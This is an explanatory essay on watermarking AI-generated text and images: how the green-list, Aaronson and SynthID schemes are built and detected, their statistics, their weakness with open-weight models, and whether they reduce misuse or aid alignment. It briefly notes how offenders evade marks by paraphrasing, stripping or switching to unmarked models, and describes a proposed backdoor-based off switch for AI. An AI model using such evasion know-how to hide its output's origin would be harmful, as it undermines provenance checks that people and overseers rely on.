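# Watermarking AI Output as a Safety Measure, and Its Conflict with Open Models

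## What an AI watermark is and how it is detected

An AI watermark is a signal, imperceptible to people, in text, images, sound or video from a generative AI model. A program with the secret key can test for the signal and estimate how likely it is that the model had a part in the work. The name comes from the marks in banknotes and writing paper, which anyone can see by holding the sheet up to the light.

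Governments and companies took up watermarking soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the summer of 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from large AI companies to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, and named watermarking as one method (Srinivasan, *Detecting AI fingerprints*, 2024). Since August 2, 2026 the European Union has required AI providers that serve its market to mark what their systems generate, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Supporters hope that marks will make fraud, impersonation and mass propaganda harder. Critics answer that a mark only records provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was made, and that anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the mark out. Both positions depend on how marks are added and detected.

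### How a language model picks a word

A large language model writes one token at a time. Tokens, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as the building blocks of generated text, may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, but for most of what follows "word" is close enough. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

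Anthropic gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". For simplicity, we can suppose that the next word can only be "overcast", with a probability of 70%, or "grey", with a probability of 30%. The sampler needs a source of randomness to choose between them, and normally uses a random number generator whose output nobody keeps.

A text watermark replaces that source of randomness with a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and the last few words and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key can later recompute the numbers from the text and check whether the words follow them more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later tell where the rolls came from.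 The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define it as a function of only the text and the key, which suits practical use because people encounter AI text without a record of the prompt.

### The green-list method

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme simple enough that later studies often use it as a baseline. Each step of generation works as follows.

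1. The network computes its usual raw score for every token.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but scrambled number, converts the previous token into a seed for a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
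5. The sampler draws the next token from these altered probabilities.

The lists depend on the previous word, so they change at every step and no word is green throughout. Adding δ multiplies a green word's odds against any red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and one is green, its chance rises from 50% to 88%. A red word with a 99.9% chance stays above 99%, even if all its rivals are green. The method therefore mainly affects choices where several words are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that bans red words outright. It is easier to analyse but produces worse text, because it may, for example, ban "Obama" after "Barack".

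In the basic version, anyone who knows the hash function can run the detector. A private version also feeds a secret key into the function, so only the key's owner, or someone with access to the owner's service, can check a text. Publishing the key would let a social media platform do its own checking. Scott Aaronson, who designed a rival scheme, pointed out in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that it would also let an evader edit a passage until the detector no longer flagged it.

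### From a count of green words to a false positive rate

A writer who has never heard of the lists will still hit green words, at the rate γ, by luck. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green words g among the T words of the text, and works out how far the count lies above what luck would give:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γT is the expected count for unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A z of 2 means the count is two standard deviations above the expected count.

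If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 130 of the words (65%) are green, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Under the normal distribution, an unmarked text scores that high with a probability of about 0.000011, or once in 90,000 texts. For a 50-word text with the same share of green words, the expected count is 25, the standard deviation is 3.54, and z is 2.1. An unmarked text scores that high about 1.7% of the time, or once in 59 texts, which makes a false positive about 1,500 times more likely than at 200 words. At a steady 65%, z equals 0.3√T, so it grows with the square root of the text's length.

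| Words, 65% of them green | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Whoever runs the detector must pick a threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly reports as marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4, which gives 3 false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts. Of the two texts above, only the 200-word one exceeds this threshold; at 65% green, a text needs about 178 words to do so. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would catch the 50-word text but would also wrongly flag 17 of every 1,000 human-written texts. Srinivasan thinks even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many uses, such as spam filtering and education.

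In practice the green share can be well above 65%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small language model, continue news articles for 200 tokens with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. On average 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and 98.4% of roughly 500 marked texts cleared the threshold. The detection rate was 76.7% with δ at 1 and 99.6% with δ at 5, so a developer can detect more marked texts by shifting the probabilities further. The team saw at most one false positive in any run. That is consistent with the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000, but runs of 500 texts are far too small to confirm it.

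The detection calculation is valid only if each word is an independent trial, and repetition violates that condition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name forty times gains forty green words from a single chance result. The paper's remedy is to count each word pair only once, however often it appears.

### Aaronson's proposal

The green-list method creates its signal by altering the model's probabilities. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, had found a way to avoid altering them in the autumn of 2022. He described the idea that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the exact rule in an AXRP interview the next year.

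For each candidate token i, the pseudorandom function takes the key and the short sequence of tokens that would end in i (five tokens in Aaronson's version) and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the network assigned to token i.

In the weather example, if the function returns 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), about 0.37, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.3), about 0.48, so "grey" wins. If the function had returned 0.7 for "grey", the word would have scored 0.30 and lost. An unlikely word can win, but only when its number is close to 1.

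This rule leaves each word's chances exactly where the network put them. Treat the r values as random, as they appear to anyone without the key. The quantity rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) falls below a level x with probability x^pᵢ. All the other tokens together stay below x with probability x^(1−pᵢ), since their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ. The chance that token i comes out on top is then

∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(pᵢ−1) · x^(1−pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ.

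*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same result in its formal setting, where statisticians call such a sampler unbiased. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson looked back on a talk he gave in October 2025 and recalled that people found it counterintuitive that the scheme changes how the probabilities are used without changing the probabilities themselves.

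To check a text, the detector recomputes r for each word in it and adds up the values of ln(1/(1 − r)). It does not need the word probabilities. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 100 words score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. In marked text the average is higher because the sampler favoured words with high values of r. It rises to 1.5 where two words were equally likely, and to about 2.9 where ten were. A hundred choices between two equally likely words would score around 150, five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Where one word was certain, the average stays at 1, so the word adds noise but no evidence.

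Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for detection grows as (1/H²) · log(1/α), where α is the acceptable error probability and H is the average entropy per token. Entropy is zero when one word is certain and largest when many are equally likely. Lowering the acceptable error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length needed, but halving the entropy quadruples it. An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. The scheme has since become a standard baseline in research, according to *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026). *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) keeps Aaronson's sampler but replaces the test with one that is, in theory, more efficient and close to the best that any scheme of this type can achieve.

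### SynthID-Text and the tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also uses a key and the preceding words, but it chooses the next token by a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. A hash of the key and the last four tokens produces a seed for several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, and the same token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares them under the second function, and compares the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

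The published experiments mostly use 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament that size would take about a billion candidates, so an efficient program instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities. Let G be the total probability of all words that score 1 in a given round. The round multiplies the probability of each word that scores 1 by 2 − G, and of each word that scores 0 by 1 − G. If "grey" (30%) scores 1 and "overcast" (70%) scores 0, then G is 0.3, "grey" rises to 51% and "overcast" falls to 49%. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" rises to 91%. If both words score the same, neither probability changes. Averaged over the four equally likely cases, the probability of "overcast" is still 70%.

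The detector averages the words' scores across all rounds. The average is one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because every round leaves less randomness in the network's choice of words.

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) classes the green-list method as biased, because it changes the word probabilities, and Aaronson's as unbiased. SynthID-Text can be either. It preserves the probabilities when each match has two candidates, but using more than two distorts them and leaves a stronger mark. Google put the unbiased version into its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic has adopted a variant of SynthID-Text for Claude.

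The watermark leaves the model's word probabilities undistorted only on average over all possible seeds. A provider uses a fixed key, so the same four words always give the same seed, which can make a text repeat itself in loops. To prevent this, SynthID-Text skips the watermark whenever the same four words have already served as a seed in that response. Several answers to one question will still resemble each other more than they would without the watermark.

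Users do not seem to notice the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. These rates cover only the feedback that users chose to give, so they are a rough measure and could miss a small loss of quality on some specialised task. In a controlled comparison, raters who saw marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking slowed generation slightly, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token on one test model.

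### Text that carries little signal

All of these schemes work only where the model has more than one plausible next word. Aaronson's examples of text that lacks this choice are a list of the first 200 prime numbers and the sentence "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. Anthropic's examples are "2 + 2 =" and the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Code is an intermediate case, because a wrong symbol breaks the program but comments can be worded freely. Proofreading leaves even less room than code, because if Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, only the corrections can carry the mark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an outside audit of the watermark in a production model, encountered the same limit, since an auditor can't measure a watermark's effect on a word choice that was already nearly certain.

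Forced words also dilute the evidence from free ones. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could have been different. In the marked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in ordinary writing. If a detector could count only those eight words, unmarked text would produce seven or more matches 3.5% of the time. But the detector cannot identify them without access to the model's probabilities, so a simple count has to include the other 47 words, about half of which match by chance. The total is then 30 or 31 matches, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. This gives a z-score of 0.8, which unmarked text reaches about one time in five.

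The misses in the green-list experiment follow this pattern. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all 375 of the rest. One of the missed texts was a sports report in which the model had reproduced a human-written article almost word for word. Its z-score was −1.13, which means it contained slightly fewer green words than expected by chance.

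Watermarks may be harder to detect in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. By Aaronson's formula, a detector needs four times as much text to reach the same confidence when the model's entropy is halved. A sampler set to a "temperature" of zero always picks the most likely word, which leaves no randomness for Aaronson's scheme or SynthID-Text to replace.

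Even a well-marked text can lose its signal later, through heavy editing or paraphrase by another model.

### Images

Pictures have more room for a hidden pattern than prose does, since small changes to many pixels escape the eye. Most image watermarks are added after the picture is finished, whereas text is marked word by word as it is generated (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). In the learned approach, one neural network adds a faint pattern and a second one recognises it. Srinivasan describes work of this kind at Meta, as well as Google's SynthID for images. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID. Many image generators begin with random static and refine it into a picture, and the "tree-ring" method, from the University of Maryland, puts a keyed pattern in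 that static. The detector runs the refinement backwards and checks the recovered static for the pattern. This method adds no visible artefacts to the finished image, but its detector needs the image model, which text detectors do not.

### Labels, metadata, logs and AI detectors

People often use "watermark" loosely for any sign that AI made something. The alternatives work differently and fail differently.

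A visible label shows viewers that content is AI-generated. OpenAI's DALL-E image generator used to put five coloured squares in the corner of its pictures, but anyone with an image editor could crop them out or paste them onto another picture.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that says how the file was made, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and attaches C2PA notes to the image files it produces. A note can hold far more detail than a watermark, and any C2PA-aware program can read it without a secret key. But the note is stored separately from the content, so none of it remains once someone strips it from the file. Plain text pasted into an email cannot carry a note at all.

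A provider could also log everything its model writes and search the log for any suspicious passage. This needs no change to the sampler and would work on text with few free choices, although a match on a list of the first hundred primes proves little, since the model would give anyone the same list. Privacy is a larger worry. People copy fragments and alter them, so the search has to allow partial matches, and Aaronson warned that a clever user could exploit the search results to learn what others had asked the model to write. He still favoured keeping logs for criminal investigations.

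AI-text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero classify text by its vocabulary, its sentence patterns and how predictable it is, without using a key. Their great advantage is that they need no cooperation from the developer, and one detector can cover many models, whereas a watermark detector finds only the marks made with its own key. Their errors are harder to bound, because nobody can derive their false positive rate from first principles as one can for a keyed count. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that these detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, though that evidence dates from 2024 or earlier and current detectors may do better. Aaronson raises the more fundamental objection that language models are trained to produce text a human would plausibly write, so the differences these tools rely on should shrink as models improve.

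### Closed and open-weight models

Every text scheme described here operates in the sampler and does not change the network's weights, the billions of trained numbers that produce the probabilities. Aaronson called his method a wrapper over the neural net, and this separation let him prove theorems about it.

Users of a closed model cannot turn off its watermarking code, because they reach the model only through its provider's service, and the provider's computers run the sampler that produces every answer. Anyone can download, run and change the trained weights of an open-weight model. Its users run the sampler on their own machines, with whatever code they like, and the developer no longer sees or controls the output. Dathathri and colleagues list this lack of control among the limitations of SynthID-Text. A developer can publish watermarking code with the weights, but users can decline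 to run it.

The alternative is to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that its output probabilities carry the mark whichever sampler is used. In 2023 Aaronson said he did not know how to do that, and researchers have since tried several methods.

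## The argument that watermarking reduces misuse

In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. A student who hands in a generated essay has to pass it off as her own. A propagandist who floods blogs with comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine needs readers to believe that real people wrote them. Someone who imitates another person's style to incriminate them needs investigators to blame that person. If a watermark made the model's involvement harder to hide, it would work against most kinds of misuse at once.

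The argument has three premises. Most misuse, meaning deliberate harm done with an AI system, depends on someone not knowing that AI produced the content. A watermark lets that person, or somebody acting for them, find out. Whoever finds out will then disbelieve the content, take it down or penalise the person who passed it off as something else. If all three premises hold, deception succeeds less often, and some people who expect it to fail won't try.

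Watermarking also spares the provider from having to judge anyone's intentions, because the watermark goes on everything the model produces. A model that refuses harmful requests has to tell them apart from innocent ones, which is often impossible from the request alone. A commenter on *Watermarking considered overrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of searching a program for security holes, which could be a step towards fixing the program or towards building a botnet. If watermarking also has almost no drawbacks for honest users, as the Gemini trial suggests, then even a modest reduction in misuse could justify it.

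### The harms that advocates name

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said that measures such as watermarking would reduce "the dangers of fraud and deception".

The promise itself was narrower. Its full wording, which also appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covers only audio and visual content, not the essays and blog comments that Aaronson had in mind. It applied to future systems and exempted content that people can readily tell from reality. The companies also agreed to build tools for checking whether a particular item came from their systems. Under the text they agreed with the White House, a mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user,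 so it can show that an item is AI-generated without showing who made it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list broader aims, which are to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and to limit the damage that AI content does to democratic processes and public trust. These aims apply to the EU's transparency rules as a whole, which also cover chatbots that people might mistake for humans and visible labels on deepfakes, so watermarks do not have to achieve them alone.

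Srinivasan's longer list of motives, collected in early 2024, adds spam, non-consensual pornography, targeted harassment, cheating in education, admissions and hiring, and doubts about the authenticity of court evidence and public comments. Providers also have their own motives. Anthropic, for example, says it is watermarking Claude's text to comply with EU law.

### Four conditions that multiply

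A watermark makes a difference to a particular case of misuse only if four conditions hold:

- coverage: the content came from a system that marks its output;
- survival: the mark is still strong enough to detect when the content reaches the person who might check it;
- checking: someone with access to the right detector runs it;
- consequence: the finding changes what happens next.

A case from the summer of 2026 met at least the first three conditions. Senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June and then largely disappeared from public view, and a picture of him in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it. The mark had survived screenshots and reposting across several platforms (The Next Web, *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its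 first high-profile deepfake*). The fourth condition is harder to assess. Snopes could give a firm answer about the picture, but it had already reached a large audience, many of whom may never have seen the correction.

Any of the conditions can fail, including the watermark's survival. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran OpenAI's checker on 200 images that people had made with an OpenAI model and posted on X in late April 2026. The checker first found watermarks in images posted on April 25. Of the 55 images posted from that day on, 36 (65%) had one. The other 19 may have lost their watermarks, or people may have generated them before OpenAI turned watermarking on, so the true survival rate could be higher. X had stripped the signed metadata from all 200 images.

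Checking for a watermark depends on people who have a detector and a reason to use it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public neither understands nor uses these tools much, although professional fact-checkers increasingly rely on them. Google's researchers write in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that watermarking will not solve misinformation or impersonation alone, and that it has to be part of a set of tools that all the major companies and governments adopt and whose findings reach the public.

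Because all four conditions have to hold in the same case, their probabilities multiply:

share of cases affected = coverage × survival × checking × consequence

Each factor applies only to the cases that met the earlier conditions. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 60% of 1,000 deceptive images come from systems that add watermarks, 600 start out marked. If 70% of those keep the mark, 420 still have it when they reach their audience. If someone checks half of them, the detector exposes 210. If exposure changes the outcome half the time, the watermark makes a difference in 105 cases, or about 10% of the original 1,000, even though each of the four factors is at least 50%.

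| Invented scenario | Coverage | Survival | Checking | Consequence | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| Every mark survives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Someone checks every image | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Offenders move to unmarked tools | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75% |
| Offenders move, and all else is perfect | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

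The product can't exceed its smallest factor. In the last row, every mark survives, someone checks every image and every finding matters, yet the watermark affects slightly fewer cases than in the first row. Starting from the first row, making the mark perfectly durable adds 4.5 percentage points, while checking every image adds 10.5, because checking starts at a lower rate. This suggests that a developer will gain little by strengthening a mark that few people look for.

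The formula leaves out deterrence. Some people may give up a plan because they expect a detector to expose it, and the images they would have made are not among the 1,000. But deterrence depends on the same four conditions. An offender has no reason to hesitate if nobody checks for the mark, or if nothing happens when someone finds it.

### Coverage among offenders

How much misuse a watermark can reach depends on its coverage among offenders, which can be very different from its coverage among all users. Suppose 95% of all AI images come from services that add watermarks, and one image in a thousand is a deliberate deception. If every deceiver switches to a model that doesn't add watermarks, overall coverage stays at about 95%, but coverage of the deceptive images falls to zero.

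Offenders have more reason than honest users to avoid a service that marks its output, and that reason gets stronger as the rest of the system improves. While nobody checks for marks, a fraudster can use whichever image generator is most convenient. Once platforms start deleting marked fakes, the fraudster has a reason to look for a generator that leaves no mark. Better checking and firmer consequences can therefore reduce coverage, so a forecast that raises those two factors while holding coverage at 0.6 will be too optimistic.

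How far coverage falls depends on how easily offenders can find a substitute. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, then both at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* that unmarked open models will remain available everywhere, whatever some jurisdictions require, because people can download them across borders. Srinivasan similarly thought policy could realistically aim to raise the barrier for all but the most sophisticated actors, so that most AI content carries a mark. Srinivasan expected watermarks to be of limited use against misinformation during elections or disasters, when malicious actors could deliberately choose unmarked models and the public must judge quickly.

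Election deception is among the harms that governments most want to prevent, and it is a hard case for watermarking. A state-backed campaign has the money and staff to run its own model, which lowers coverage. A fake recording that appears two days before a vote can also mislead voters before anyone publishes a finding, which lowers consequence even if the recording carries a watermark and somebody checks for it.

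### When knowing the origin helps

Aaronson's first premise was that most misuse relies on hiding the AI's involvement. He limited this claim to the misuses he could think of, and all his examples involved deceiving people about who had written something. The premise fits other harms less well. A useful test is to ask what false belief a harm depends on, and whether learning that AI produced the content would correct it.

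| Misuse | False belief it relies on | Does learning that AI made the content correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake photo or recording of a real person | The person did or said this | Usually |
| Generated coursework | The student wrote it | Yes |
| Thousands of fake comments | Many people hold this view | Yes, if someone checks them together |
| Scam e-mail in a bank's name | The bank sent it | No, since a real bank may also use AI |
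| False article about a medical treatment | The treatment works | Only indirectly |
| Sexual deepfake | Often none | The harm remains |
| Malware or weapons instructions | None | No |

The argument works best for fake recordings and generated coursework. A video of a prime minister announcing a new fine persuades people because they think it shows a real event, and a mark showing that it came from a video generator removes that reason to believe it. Such fakes are common. Of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined, 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought, most often through AI-generated video or audio. The argument fits coursework even better, because the offence is misstating who did the work.

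Watermarking can also help detect fake comments, but only when someone tests many of them together. A 50-word comment with the 65% share of green words used in the earlier examples has a z-score of 2.1, which is too weak to act on. If an investigator suspects that twenty such comments come from one network and tests them as a single 1,000-word text, the z-score rises to 9.5. This assumes that one provider's model wrote all twenty and that the comments don't keep repeating the same phrases.

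Fraud appears on the official lists, but detecting AI output would help against only some kinds of it. The victim of a cloned voice believes that a relative is speaking, and a detector running on the call could in principle correct that. The victim of a scam e-mail believes that the bank sent it. Learning that a language model wrote the message doesn't settle whether the bank sent it, because the bank may use a language model too, and a scammer can also write the e-mail by hand. *Watermarking considered overrated* argues more generally that people usually want to know whether a text's supposed author stands behind it. A digital signature from the bank would show that, whatever tool the bank had used to write the message.

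Watermarks also can't show whether a claim is accurate, which limits their use against misinformation. A false article about a cancer cure is just as false if a person wrote it, and a true one may carry a watermark. A mark might still make readers more cautious, or help a platform notice that one operator is producing hundreds of articles a day. Srinivasan also reports that some scholars doubt that producing such material was ever the main obstacle. Photoshop made convincing fakes possible long ago, and for disinformation and spam the harder part may be getting the content in front of people. If so, watermarking addresses the easier part of the offender's task, although Srinivasan still thinks that generative AI has made it much cheaper to produce fakes in bulk.

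Sexual deepfakes harm their victims even when every viewer knows the pictures are fake. A watermark helps in the narrower case where someone presents the image as real, for instance to blackmail the victim or get her fired. Klyman and DiResta conclude that watermarking will not solve the problem of non-consensual intimate imagery. Apps that "undress" people alter an existing photograph, and at the time the two found relatively little evidence that watermarks worked well on such images. They would rather have governments regulate the harm itself.

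Origin can also matter because a mark that identifies the service could lead the police to a company that still has records of who made the image. This would help even when nobody was deceived, but it depends on the records as much as on the watermark, and a model running on the offender's own computer leaves no records with a provider.

The argument doesn't apply to content that is harmful regardless of who or what produced it. Malware and instructions for making a poison work equally well with or without a watermark. The Commission follows this reasoning in its guidelines, which exempt source code, including comments integral to it, and messages that pass only between machines, because the purpose of marking is to help people distinguish AI content from other content. Providers have to deal with malware and poison instructions by other means, such as refusing the request or monitoring how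 people use the model.

### The reply from casual misuse

Advocates of watermarking argue that it can reduce misuse because many offenders are not determined to evade it. They mostly concede, as Aaronson did in his 2022 lecture, the usual objection that determined offenders will escape it by having another model paraphrase the text, processing the image until the mark fades, or using a tool that never added one. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat in 2023 that only some users are bad actors, and only some of those know how to disturb a watermark. Klyman and DiResta are sceptical about most of the claims for watermarking, but still consider it worth pursuing because it adds friction for the average user and so probably reduces the volume of manipulative content. One commenter on *Watermarking considered overrated* thought much spam probably came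 from unsophisticated people who wouldn't remove a mark even if spam filters looked for it, but doubted that AI spam was a serious problem.

The strength of this reply depends on how much real misuse is careless. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of real-world cases, offers some support. The most common tactics were imitating real people and falsifying evidence, and most reported cases took little technical skill because the offenders used features available to anyone. But even an unskilled offender can avoid the mark by switching to a website that doesn't add one, as long as they know that some websites add marks and others don't.

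Fact checks provide more direct evidence. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, from the University of Westminster and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reviewed 112 fact checks, published between January 2025 and March 2026, of content that AI had or might have produced. In 36 of them (32%), the fact-checkers had found what the study calls a watermark, a broad term that here includes visible logos from generators such as Grok and Sora and, in eight cases, a written disclaimer or a user's name. In 13 cases (12%), the only mark was a hidden SynthID signal. In most of the 36 cases, the people who made or spread the content could have cropped out the mark or avoided it by choosing another tool, but they had not done so.

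That third could be too high or too low as an estimate of careless misuse. It could be too high because fact-checkers tend to drop investigations that lead nowhere, and a watermark is the strongest evidence they can get, so marked items are probably more likely to end up in a published fact check. Some of the people responsible also weren't hiding anything. In 11 cases the account admitted to using AI, and some accounts described themselves as satirical. The estimate could be too low because many of the unmarked items may have come from tools that add no mark, so their makers had nothing to remove and could have been just as careless. The study period also ended before OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images, so a similar sample today might contain more hidden marks. And AI's role was certain in only 33 of the 112 cases, so the total may include some items that people made by hand.

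The sample does show that the fakes British fact-checkers deal with, most of which concern politics, often still carry a mark. This finding can't be extended to the other harms that advocates list, because only one of the 112 items was classed as a scam, two were chatbot text, and none was a sexual fake. Students and fraudsters may be more or less careful about removing marks than people who post political videos.

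Even a reliable count of careless offenders would not measure how much harm they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careless and careful people each make half of all fakes. Careless people use a marked tool 90% of the time, and 90% of their marks survive, so 81% of their fakes reach the public with a detectable mark. For careful people both rates are 10%, so only 1% of their fakes do. Overall, 41% of fakes carry a detectable mark. These account for 41% of the damage if all fakes are equally harmful, but only 9% if a careful person's fake does nine times as much damage as a careless person's.

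Some evidence suggests that much casual fakery does little harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 items had no or very limited potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed them. The other 46 could have contributed to harms such as financial loss, abuse or public disorder, so detecting a watermark on one of those would be useful.

The friction that Klyman and DiResta describe also deters some offenders more than others. Suppose finding and setting up a model that leaves no mark takes four hours. Someone who wants one fake picture of a neighbour may decide it isn't worth the time. An operator who plans to post 10,000 comments spends the same four hours once, or less than a second and a half per comment. Watermarking is therefore better at discouraging the occasional prankster, the student with one essay due and the impulsive harasser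 than at preventing manipulation at scale, unless large operators are careless too.

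## Whether watermarking serves alignment or only provenance

People who call watermarking a safety measure can mean quite different things. They may mean that it records where content came from, that it reduces misuse, or that it helps with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others, and each needs something different to be true:

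- Recording origin: a detector finds the mark in most of what the model wrote and almost never in anything else.
- Reducing misuse: fewer harmful deceptions succeed than would have succeeded without the mark, which depends on coverage, survival, checking and consequence.
- Helping alignment: the mark changes what the model tries to do, or gives the people overseeing it a better chance of noticing and stopping it when it pursues the wrong aim.

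The claim about origin is well supported for long, unedited text in which the model had several plausible words to choose from. The claim about misuse has some support, mostly where offenders are careless, and the claim about alignment is the hardest to defend.

### The case that a watermark only records origin

A watermark that the sampler adds doesn't change the network, and Raschka notes in *Claude text watermarking* that Claude's watermark needs no retraining. Because the network stays the same, the watermark can't improve the model. If a model helps users plan frauds, it will still do so after the provider turns watermarking on, though the provider will be able to identify the text as the model's.

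EU law also treats origin and acceptability as separate questions. In paragraph 96 of its guidelines, the European Commission states that a mark or label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal. If someone reports a labelled deepfake as possible child sexual abuse material, the platform has to judge it under criminal law alone. Under paragraph 25, a provider also does not make its system lawful by meeting its transparency duties. The Commission's example is emotion recognition in workplaces, which the AI Act prohibits even if the employer discloses it.

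A marked deepfake is therefore as unlawful as an unmarked one, so nobody should read a mark as a sign that the content is acceptable. This doesn't count against the claim about misuse, since a platform can use marks to find deepfakes and then judge them on other grounds.

Researchers have often treated watermarking as separate from alignment. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop held at Google in October 2023, discusses model alignment, model inspection, and watermarking for provenance as separate technologies. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson went through eight approaches to aligning a very powerful AI, including off switches, running the AI inside a simulated world, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). Watermarking was not among them, and he discussed it afterwards, when he turned to his own projects.

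One of those projects illustrates how a hidden signal might serve alignment directly. Cryptographers had worked out how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network, so that a secret input makes it behave in a way its trainer has chosen, and nobody can find the backdoor by studying the weights. Aaronson proposed using this as an off switch. Humans would keep the secret input, and an AI could not remove the switch without rebuilding itself from scratch. The proof covered only very shallow networks, and he presented the idea as something to try. If such a switch worked, it would give people control over what the AI does, which a watermark can't do because it only affects what they can later find out about the AI's output.

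### The case for counting it as safety work

Aaronson nevertheless presented watermarking as his main safety project at OpenAI. He had looked for work that OpenAI could deploy in its current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had feared that nothing would meet all three criteria, but watermarking did, provided that "safety" includes concerns about plagiarism and propaganda.

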